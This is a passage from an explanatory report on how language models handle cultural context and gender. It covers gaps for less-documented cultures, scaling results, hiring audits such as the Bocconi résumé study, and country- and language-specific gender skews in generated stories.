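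Real questions leave out the place too. A model that says the school year starts in September is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan, even though its training text may well have included all the dates. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built a test of 1,700 such questions in English, each with different correct answers for two countries. They also trained language models from scratch on news articles, some with the article's web address, country and continent at the top and some without. A model succeeds on a question if its scores favour the right answer for both countries.

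| Model size | Labels only in the prompt | Labels in training as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Tripling the size of the model improved results far more than adding labels to its training, though the best model still failed on three quarters of the questions. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of a two-point gain. When they left one continent's articles out of the training, adding labels did not make up for the missing articles.

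The web address was the most useful label. It gave most of the improvement in predicting text, and adding the country changed little. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also found that full domain names worked much better than their endings, and suggests that labels help by grouping documents from the same source or on the same topic. A newspaper's name may therefore provide more of the relevant context than its country does.

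Without labels, a model can still use the language of a question as a cue. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag the cultural content of 5.6 million training examples. Among the Spanish-language documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, though Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. A model that relies on language alone will therefore lean towards Spanish customs when a Mexican asks. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), an early test of opinions, found that translating the questions was not enough to steer a model towards the target country's answers. Naming the country works more often. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found that it brought the answers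 of GPT-4 and its immediate successors closer to local ones for 71–81% of the countries and territories tested.

Sahu and colleagues then fine-tuned a model of 3.35 billion parameters on the same examples with and without their tags. The tags raised its score by 8 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, and lowered it by 1 point on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. The tags also recorded topic, task and language, so the 8 points are not all due to culture. Tags can sort the facts in the examples but can't add any, which is consistent with the different results on the two tests.

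The dinner example also assumes that everyone in a culture agrees. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared the answers of models told to respond as members of a culture with those of demographic groups within that culture. The models' answers were closer to those of some groups than others, and the closest groups varied between communities. Even a correct country label therefore doesn't determine which group's version of a custom the model will give.

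### Cultures with few examples

Even when a model correctly identifies the culture a question concerns, its training data may contain too little about that culture. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of questions with about 10,000.

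People given the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had many relevant documents removed. This is good evidence that the documents cause much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts, even though a manual check found relevant information in only about 60% of them.

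Collecting more of the usual text would not help much, because a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different groups had assembled and found that they ranked facts by frequency in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

A more recent formula combines frequency with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the title, authors and other details matched real publications. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

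$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters add about 0.22 to the quality of the Llama models, and ten times as many works add about 0.08 across model families. By these figures, a model 2.3 times larger can do as well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

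That is much more hopeful than Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The two results measure different things, because Smith and colleagues let the models choose which references to give, and a model can choose famous ones even on an obscure topic. When a person asks about a particular wedding custom, the model can't substitute a better-known fact.

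References and trivia are also only stand-ins for customs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts the recall of general facts across languages, from early in training. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found a different pattern for foods, names and places associated with Arab culture. When tested in Arabic, models did worst on the items that appeared most often in a pretraining corpus, rating Western alternatives as more likely even in sentences about Arab settings. The study links similar failures in English to names that have several meanings. A word's count can therefore overstate how often the text uses it in its cultural sense.

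Many cultural items barely appear in any reference work. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes a data set in which most cultural entities have only a few links to others and many lack a Wikipedia article. Sahu and colleagues write that the customs of rarely mentioned regions are "doubly-hard" to learn, because what is written about them is also likely to be in a language with little text.

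Data from later training stages contains less about culture than pretraining data does. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their pretraining sample, 12% of their sample of OLMo 3's instruction examples and under 1% of a mostly mathematical collection for training step-by-step reasoning. The pretraining sample took the same number of documents from most languages, so 65% isn't the share a model would see in training. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. The drop is too large for either problem to explain, but Sahu and colleagues did not measure how much cultural knowledge a model loses as a result.

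### Explicit and tacit knowledge

People could write down some of what the examples lack. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that AI systems should accept such knowledge directly. His essay *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), in Communications of the ACM, starts from Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what people use without being able to state it, as when they recognise a face. Explicit knowledge is what they can put into words, such as the rules of a kosher diet.

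Kambhampati accepts that learning from examples was the right approach to recognizing faces and voices, since nobody could write the rules. But he objects that researchers then used it for everything. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple and known. He has also heard of companies that turn their written procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and works them out by watching colleagues. Such an employee might notice how the company really works, but would be very inefficient. Kambhampati also thinks that relying only on examples causes much of the bias in AI systems and makes their decisions hard to contest.

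Defenders of learning reply that human brains also began without explicit knowledge and developed it, so learned systems may too. Kambhampati conceded in 2021 that this might happen but thought they were far from it. Language models can now use written advice in a prompt, which weakens his description of learned systems as ones that can't use it. *CultureForest* (2026) asked models to judge whether described actions were acceptable in a given country, and adding the three relevant norms to the prompt improved every model's score.

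Having a norm available is still different from applying it. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models but recognised the smallest share of the underlying norms. *CultureForest* counted a norm as recognised if the model accepted it as true and rejected its negation. The smallest models were about equally accurate whether or not they recognised the norms behind a question. Kambhampati concedes that nobody has a fully principled way to combine explicit knowledge with learning, and that a written rule may only be a starting point that training refines.

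A harder problem for his argument is that customs are only partly explicit. It is easy to write down that guests should leave a little food, but people learn at the table how much to leave, whether the rule covers children, and when a host would find it fussy. *CultureForest* tries to record some of this by asking whether breaking a norm is ever acceptable. Eating with a fork in China sometimes is, while eating pork in a Muslim community is not. However, a label of "sometimes" doesn't specify the circumstances. Prabhakaran and colleagues go further and doubt that culture can be encoded at all, because people constantly transmit and transform it.

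That doubt applies to learned systems as well as to written rules. A system can learn a custom that nobody can state, but only if somebody has recorded it. Systems learned to recognise faces because photographs show faces, whether or not anyone can describe them. Text records a custom only if somebody mentions it or follows it in writing. A model can learn forms of address, which are tacit knowledge, because letters and chat messages use them. A host's glance at an empty plate does not appear in text unless somebody describes it.

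### Accounts by outsiders

Written accounts of a custom depend on who finds it worth mentioning. If visitors to a country describe only the one dinner in ten that includes a ritual toast, a model trained on their accounts will learn that toasts are universal there. Local people may not correct this imbalance, since they have little reason to write about an ordinary dinner.

In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) tested whether models write about cultures from an outsider's viewpoint. Five models wrote interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries, and another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. Depending on the model, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 5–21% of the scripts set in the United States and 73–94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Typical words also differed, with "inclusion" and "individualism" in American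 scripts, "lantern" and "piety" in Chinese ones, and "tribes" in those set in Papua New Guinea.

The models are old, including GPT-4o, and most are small. The result is also about the viewpoint of the output, so it does not show who wrote the training text. Wan and colleagues suggest that the models are less familiar with other cultures, which could produce the same pattern even if local authors wrote every document. A reporter who works in English may also have good reason to sound like a visitor in some of these countries.

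To test the explanation, researchers would need to know both where a document comes from and which place it describes. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded only where each document came from, and Sahu and colleagues recorded only what it was about. With both labels, researchers could separate a Japanese newspaper's report on a Japanese wedding from an American travel blog's, and train a separate model on each kind.

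### The argument from scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building in human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a system by adding what they know about the problem, but that computing power keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that exploit it perform much better over a somewhat longer period. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

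Learning from examples also replaced hand-written grammars in machine translation, and the argument for it seems even stronger for culture. There are far more customs than grammatical rules, and they change faster, so any list of them will be incomplete and partly out of date. Real text also contains many more cues than the dinner example, such as spelling, currency, surnames, street names and holidays. These hint at where a writer lives, and a model that uses them predicts the next word better. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring the culture, even though nobody has labelled it. A larger model trained on text about thousands of customs may also make sensible predictions about one that rarely appears in its training data.

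Because people gave it the complete rules, a chess program can find out who won millions of games without a person judging the result, but no program can simulate a dinner and find out whether the host took offence. Extra computing power helps to extract what recordings of human behaviour contain, so the argument from scale depends on how much information about customs those recordings hold.

### What larger models change

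Larger models are better at using information about a culture, as they were when Mukherjee and colleagues named the country in the prompt. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025), models inferred cultural norms from questionnaires, and a small model benefited more from the norms larger models wrote than from its own.

Progress is weaker where cultures resemble each other. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked models to identify varieties of English from conversations. Accuracy rose with model size but levelled off among the largest models. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and labelled 31% of the Canadian conversations as American. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found a similar limit in survey answers. Models adjusted in roughly the right direction for India or Kenya, whose answers differ from English-speaking defaults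 in many ways. They often gained little for Britain and Canada, where only a few small adjustments are needed. Larger models therefore solve much of the missing-context problem when the cues are strong. If a question has no cue at all, the dinner-guest calculation applies to a model of any size.

For cultures with few examples, the question is whether they catch up or only improve along with everyone else. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models over a hundredfold range of computing power. They compared the models' error *E* in predicting written English from various countries with the error on American English:

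$$G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{country}}(F)}{E_{\text{US}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

*F* is the amount of computation and *γ* sets the initial gap. A negative exponent means the country is catching up. Every variety improved in absolute terms, but the gaps changed differently.

| Variety of English | Gap to American English with ten times the computation |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3–0.5% |
| Singapore | Almost unchanged |
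| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3–0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5–0.9% |

Varieties of English from countries with more English speakers online did better, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten varieties. When Held and colleagues gave a model of fixed size more text from the same mixture, all varieties improved in parallel. The differences came from making the models larger. These models are small by current standards, and how well a model predicts Nigerian prose doesn't directly measure its knowledge of Nigerian customs. Still, the experiment shows that models can improve overall while falling further behind on a less documented population.

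The same models did narrow gaps between academic subjects. On one corpus, their error was 29% higher in the humanities than in science and technology at the smallest scale, but within 5% at the largest. The S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted could explain such mixed results. Suppose common facts are always two units ahead of rare ones on the curve's input scale. A small model might then recall 12% of the common facts and 2% of the rare ones, a medium one 73% and 27%, and a very large one 98% and 88%. The gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 46, then shrink back to 10.

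Tests of cultural norms do not yet show which part of the curve current models are on. *CultureForest* reports that larger models score higher on average, but that the gap between the best- and worst-served of 53 countries and regions does not shrink. Its detailed results are mixed, however. When models had to judge each action separately, the gap fell from 45 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 35 for the 72-billion one. A gap between two extremes is also a noisy measure. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion on Arabic tasks but worse on Bengali ones, although the two come from different releases. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) also finds that newer and more capable models do not reliably lean less towards American values. The safest reading is that larger models recall rare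 cultural facts better, but are not guaranteed to serve all cultures equally at any size tested so far.

None of these experiments measures unwritten custom. *CultureForest* takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website of written descriptions, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing any of the customs that people leave unsaid. A larger model might infer some of them from novels, chat messages or video, where people follow customs without explaining them. It might also learn to tell local authors from visitors and write like either on request, but only with enough text by local authors. If nearly everything written about a village comes from visitors, the model with the lowest loss is the one that best reproduces the visitors' account, and someone from the village would have to supply what that account leaves out.

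## How much gender bias do current systems show, and does it change with language and country?

Current language models treat women and men differently even when they are otherwise identical. In hiring tests that score applicants one at a time, the differences are mostly small, and whether they favor women or men depends on the occupation, the task and the language of the prompt.

Researchers usually measure these differences with a correspondence experiment, in which they compare the responses to job applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's gender, such as the name. Economists designed the method to test human employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, using applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The method avoids most of the argument over reference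 distributions, because two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same score whatever the share of women in the occupation.

### Résumés for 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?* (2026), a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, covers two steps of a job application, in which a model writes a résumé and a model then scores it. The six models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026).

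The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, sixty per model and occupation. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept the other conditions the same. Models then rated how well each candidate suited the job and recommended a salary. Elass (2024) had publicly registered the plan two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

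The résumés already differed in content. Those for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, then trained a separate program to predict each applicant's gender from the remaining words. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Hiding applicants' names from a screening model would therefore not hide their gender, at least in résumés that a model has written. In a related study in *Nature*, ChatGPT's résumés for hypothetical women portrayed them as younger and less experienced than men (described in Stanford, 2025).

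Antipov reports these differences in the second step:

| Measure | Occupations | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability score | Under 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Suitability score | Over 80% women | Higher by about as much |
| Suitability score | All | Almost no difference |
| Passing the first screen | Under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended salary | All | 1.6% lower |

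### Gaps that cancel out in the average

The average gap in scores is close to zero because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Let *d*ⱼ be women's average score minus men's in occupation *j*, as a percentage of the men's score. An auditor can average the gaps themselves or their sizes:

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{98}\sum_{j=1}^{98} d_j \qquad\qquad \overline{|d|}=\frac{1}{98}\sum_{j=1}^{98}|d_j|$$

Suppose women score 2.7% lower than men in 30 occupations, 2.7% higher in another 30 and the same in the remaining 38. The average difference is zero, but the average absolute difference is 1.65%. Chance differences don't cancel out in the absolute average, so even a perfectly fair model would score above zero. An auditor can estimate the score expected by chance by shuffling the gender labels and recalculating the average.

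Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says the models mirror the labour market, penalising whichever gender is the minority in an occupation. He adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That goes a little too far, because the reported gaps come from the most segregated occupations and are weak evidence of bias in those with a more even mix.

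If most women apply for jobs that many women do, and most men for jobs that many men do, this pattern helps the typical applicant of either sex. It hurts people who apply for jobs done mostly by the other sex, such as a woman applying to be an electrician or a man applying to be a nursery teacher. A small penalty for such applicants would help keep occupations segregated even if women as a group lost nothing on average.

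An average also hid a gap in older systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs and found error rates as high as 35% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the same three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had rates of 31% and 23%. Combinations of gender and race matter for language models too, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), which covers five models that scored some 361,000 fictitious résumés.

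### From a score to a rejection

Even a 2.7% difference in score can matter when a screening system turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose men's scores average 75 points and women's 73, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Score needed to pass | Men who pass | Women who pass | Difference | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50.0% | 44.7% | 5.3 points | 89% |
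| 95 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 2.0 points | 78% |

The stricter screen has the smaller difference in percentage points but lowers a woman's relative chances more. The 4.8-point difference in the Bocconi simulation is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Women's chances of passing would be about 10% lower than men's if half the men passed, and almost 50% lower if only 10% of the men passed.

The researchers also separated the effect of the résumé's content from the effect of the gender label. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the average score of résumés written for gender *a* and labelled as gender *b*, with *f* for female and *m* for male. The total gap then has two parts:

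$$S(f,f)-S(m,m)=\underbrace{S(f,f)-S(m,f)}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{S(m,f)-S(m,m)}_{\text{label}}$$

Models could score the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording they had chosen for women and men also affected the score. A woman who writes her résumé with one model and has it scored by another that the employer uses may therefore be disadvantaged by both the wording and her stated gender.

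Gender differences in salary recommendations do not cancel out in the same way. The models recommended 1.6% less for women overall, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the actual gender pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186. The candidates were comparable, so the fair difference would be zero. Carrasco Farré points out that the difference is far below the real pay gap, but the real gap also reflects differences in occupation, hours and experience.

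The results also depend on how the model learns the applicant's gender. When the researchers gave a male or female name instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended more. A name also hints at age, class and ethnicity, so the two tests do not measure quite the same thing.

### Instructions to be fair

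The Bocconi researchers found that telling the models to ignore gender changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women had a large effect in every kind of occupation. Carrasco Farré puts it at more than 20% of the score, or over seven times the gap that the instruction would need to close. In an occupation where women already had an advantage, the instruction made the skew worse.

A neutral instruction may have a weak effect because it doesn't specify any change. A model that associates electricians with men has no separate number for electricians without that association to use instead. The instruction to favour women specifies the direction of the change but not its size.

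When the prompts included detailed education and work experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike, presumably because the model had less to invent, but the differences in scoring remained. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) concludes that applicants should supply concrete details and check how the model used them. That is reasonable advice for writing a résumé, but applicants can't control how a gender label affects the scoring by an employer's model.

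### Why hiring tests disagree about who is favoured

Earlier audits reached conflicting results. *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects language models, lists work that found little or no gender bias, a preference for men, a preference for women, and effects that depend on the context. Carrasco Farré thinks the results conflict because gender gaps cancel out across occupations, so an audit's result would depend on which occupations it included.

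*Auditing large language models*, a study of teaching applications, reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this results from developers' attempts to correct biases during post-training. The OLMo studies make that plausible, because post-training raised the share of women in those models' stories. But most American schoolteachers are women, so a model that reproduces the labour market's gender balance would also favour women for these jobs, and a study of one occupation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

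*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real online job advertisements from India, asking them to choose between a man and an equally qualified woman for an interview. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women got between 1.4% and 87.3% of the callbacks, depending on the model.

Such extreme figures seem to contradict a gap of 2.7%, but the tasks differ. A model that must choose between two equal candidates cannot call it a tie. If it leans slightly towards men and always gives the likelier answer, women get almost no callbacks. A score out of a hundred would record the same leaning as a difference of a point or two. The alternative is to ask for a yes or no on each résumé separately. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* takes the difference between the two acceptance rates, the callback gap, as its measure:

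$$\Delta_{\text{gender}}=\big[\hat P(\text{yes}\mid\text{male})-\hat P(\text{yes}\mid\text{female})\big]\times 100$$

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied it to thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs of résumés for each.

Choosing between two candidates has another problem, because models often prefer whichever candidate appears in a particular position. *Fragile preferences* measured how often three older, small models chose the candidate in their preferred position:

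| Model | Two candidates of the same gender | One man and one woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 72.3% |

GPT-4o-mini slightly preferred women, choosing them 54.8% of the time, but the order in which the candidates were listed mattered far more. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) also found a strong order effect in most of the 22 models it tested. An auditor who always lists the man first would mistake this effect for gender bias. Presenting each pair in both orders prevents that mistake, but it doesn't protect an applicant whom an employer's software lists second.

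Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) summarised an early version of the Bocconi experiments as showing that leading models discriminate against women. In the 2026 version, which used newer models, the average score gap was near zero. In both versions, the models recommended lower pay for women, and effects were larger in male-dominated occupations. Newer models may be less biased against women overall, but a different set of occupations or a different scoring method could also explain the smaller gap.

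### Advice, judgements and summaries

Gender can also affect the career advice chatbots give. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 responses, in which models gave the same job candidate different salary advice depending on gender. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) adds that the models set lower salary targets for women. Caregiving benefits may be worth a lot to someone with children or elderly parents, but knowing that a user is a woman isn't enough to tell whether she has either. A lower starting salary also usually carries over into later raises.

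A user's writing style can change a chatbot's answer even if the user never mentions gender. *Se l’IA riscrive la tua email* (veb.it, 2026) describes an experiment in which Johns Hopkins University researchers kept the facts in office emails and job applications the same and changed only the style. When the request contained hedges, pleasantries and other features associated with women's writing, the chatbots' drafts had a poorer vocabulary and less complex arguments. The models may be matching the user's tone, which would affect a man who writes in this style just as much. Women would still get worse drafts on average if more women than men write this way. The evidence is weaker than for résumés because veb.it is a general-interest site and gives few details of the measurements.

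Models treat men worse than women in some tasks. GAMA-Bench, a test from June 2026, gave ten models 1,298 conflict scenarios, and the models judged men more harshly than women. This may be consistent with the résumé results. The same stereotype of women as kind and cooperative could lead a model to excuse a woman in a quarrel and to praise her helpfulness in a résumé when it should describe her technical skill.

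In health care, gender bias can depend more on the model than on the task. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Rickman, who took 617 real long-term-care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men, but described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference. The bias is therefore avoidable in this task, but a hospital would have to run such a test to find out which model avoids it.

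### What models know about a country and what they write

The American labour market is a poor guide to gender patterns in other countries. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), economists at the University of Guanajuato in Mexico, also found that gender gaps in how models score résumés vary by occupation, and they call for fairness tests that fit the local context.

To compare countries, researchers need to know what people in each one associate with women and men. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements: 205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. They asked participants who usually does each of 12 occupations and 10 domestic tasks. Answers ranged from −2 for "almost always done by men" to +2 for "almost always done by women".

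The countries differed most over service jobs. Americans saw secretaries as mostly women, while Indians saw them as mostly men. Americans also saw hairdressing as strongly female, but Indians saw it as close to neutral. The American answers had a correlation of 0.95 with official employment statistics. For India the correlation was only 0.42 across all twelve occupations but 0.89 for five formal ones, such as doctor and teacher. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women. The respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than their countries' populations, and only 30 were American.

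The researchers then asked eight models the survey questions directly. Next, they asked each model to write something, such as a film, a podcast or a short video, about a person of a given nationality doing one of the 22 tasks. The prompt did not mention gender, and a second model identified the protagonist's gender. A woman counted as +2, a man as −2 and an unclear case as 0.

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models came close to local opinion, with an average correlation of 0.81. Correlation alone would miss a uniform skew, though. If a model moved every role one point towards men, the correlation would stay the same. Kazemi and colleagues therefore also estimated the shift itself:

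$$\text{score}=\beta\cdot\text{writing}+\text{model}+\text{task}+\text{nationality}+\text{error}$$

Here *writing* is 1 for generated media and 0 for a direct answer, and the next three terms account for stable differences between models, tasks and nationalities. The estimate for *β* was −0.72 (95% confidence interval −1.10 to −0.34), so writing media shifted the models' output towards men by almost three quarters of a step on the survey's scale.

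The models' direct answers implied that men do 44% of the work on average, but 66% of the protagonists they wrote were men. Studies of film and television have found that about 75% of protagonists there are men. The gap between answers and stories was largest for cooks, who were 16% male in the direct answers and 79% male in the stories. The percentages are approximate because they are based on the assumption that "most often done by men" means 75% male.

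Some of the shift could come from the scoring. A direct answer can be moderate, but a protagonist is usually a man or a woman, so most stories score +2 or −2. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to the three values used for the stories, about three quarters of the shift remained, though it was only marginally significant under their strictest test. A tendency to exaggerate the likelier gender cannot explain the result for cooks, because it would have made an occupation that models describe as female even more so. The similarity to films suggests that the models had learned from scripts and stories which gender is usually cast in each occupation, as well as facts about who does the work, but the researchers did not examine the training data to confirm this.

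One model's results suggest that training data may influence gender bias. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose stories leaned more towards women than its direct answers did. Its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations in which most of the users were pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same base model, had a male shift of 0.75.

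The result also seems to conflict with the finding for OLMo 3, whose English stories included more women than labour statistics would suggest. Kazemi and colleagues think that naming a role, a country and a language affects the result, as does the method of identifying gender. The baselines also differ, since OLMo 3 was compared with the US workforce and this study compared each model with its own direct answers.

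### The language of the prompt

When Kazemi and colleagues wrote the prompts in English and named India, Kenya or Nigeria, the male shift was small and not statistically significant. It was much larger in most of the local languages.

| Language | Country | Grammatical gender | Male shift compared with English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | India | Yes | Four to six times larger |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | No | Four to six times larger |
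| Swahili | Kenya | No | About twice as large |
| Hausa | Nigeria | Yes | No effect |

Grammatical gender alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between languages. Hindi verbs and adjectives often show whether the subject is male or female, which may lead a writer to default to the masculine, but Yoruba had a similar shift without having grammatical gender. Hausa had no shift, even though it has masculine and feminine nouns and pronouns. The stories and scripts available in each language may matter more, but with only four languages, this is a guess. An audit in English alone would have missed the problem for Hindi and Yoruba speakers.

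The researchers tried three instructions for correcting the stories. Asking for balanced representation made almost every model overshoot towards women. For GPT-5.1, it changed the correlation with local opinion from 0.45 to −0.22, so the model tended to cast women in roles that people associate with men. Telling the model not to default to a male protagonist reduced the correlation to −0.09. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. The models could state the local pattern when asked directly, but they did not apply it in their stories. The researchers did not test an irrelevant extra instruction as a control, so part of the change may come from lengthening the prompt.

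Grammar matters directly in translation, because a translator into Spanish usually has to choose between a masculine and a feminine job title even when the original gives no clue. Recent tests of translation from Hungarian and Basque found a heavy preference for masculine forms. Judging how much of that preference is bias is harder in Spanish than in English, because Spanish speakers traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender. *Médico* may therefore reflect a grammatical convention more than a belief that doctors are men.

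The two explanations make different predictions about jobs that people associate with women. A system that follows the convention would use the masculine for a nurse of unspecified gender, while one that follows stereotypes would choose the feminine *enfermera*. Rózsavári's fifty Hungarian occupations were all traditionally male, so both explanations predict the same result for them. A better test would mix traditionally male and female occupations and add sentences whose context reveals the person's gender. Getting the gender wrong in those sentences is a mistranslation under any convention.

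### From experiments to real hiring

A correspondence experiment varies only the sign of gender between two test applications, so it can establish that this sign caused the difference in score. It establishes this only for the model, prompt and documents tested. The Bocconi study used résumés that models had written in English for the US labour market, and it followed no real applicants. An employer may use another model or prompt, or have a recruiter read the applications the model rejects. The study also does not compare the models with human recruiters, who have their own biases.

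Tests that change only the gender label also miss some kinds of unequal treatment. For example, a model that marks down every applicant with a two-year career break would pass, because it treats a man and a woman with identical résumés the same. But if more women than men take such breaks, the model will reject more women. Detecting this requires real people's applications.

Records from a hiring tool in actual use offer evidence about race, though not gender. A Stanford-led study of assessments from the hiring platform pymetrics found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced if employers had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position, according to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they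 combined the results for different positions, a mistake that would also hide the gender gaps in the Bocconi study. In real records, unlike in experiments, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the tool. If many employers use the same tool, an applicant may also be rejected everywhere, a risk that a test of one employer cannot detect, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

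Field experiments can combine real applicants with random assignment. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, used one to study how recorded interviews and AI assessment affect applicants and employers. To measure gender bias, an employer could randomly send some applications to a model and others to a recruiter, then compare the shares of women and men who pass in each occupation. But if half the men pass and women make up a tenth of the applicants, the employer would need about 9,400 applications for a single occupation to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points, and more to compare the model with recruiters. Few employers receive that many, which is one reason most of the evidence still comes from invented applicants.

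## Which cultures do current systems favour, and how reliable are the measurements?

On questionnaires about values, most language models have so far given answers close to those of people in Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. When a prompt asks for a cultural example but leaves the country open, models usually choose a country where people speak the language of the prompt, and otherwise often choose Japan or the United States. The same model can produce both results, because the questionnaires measure the opinions it gives, while the open prompts measure only which country it mentions. Researchers also test whether models can identify which names and assumptions fit a given place.

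### Survey answers on a map of values

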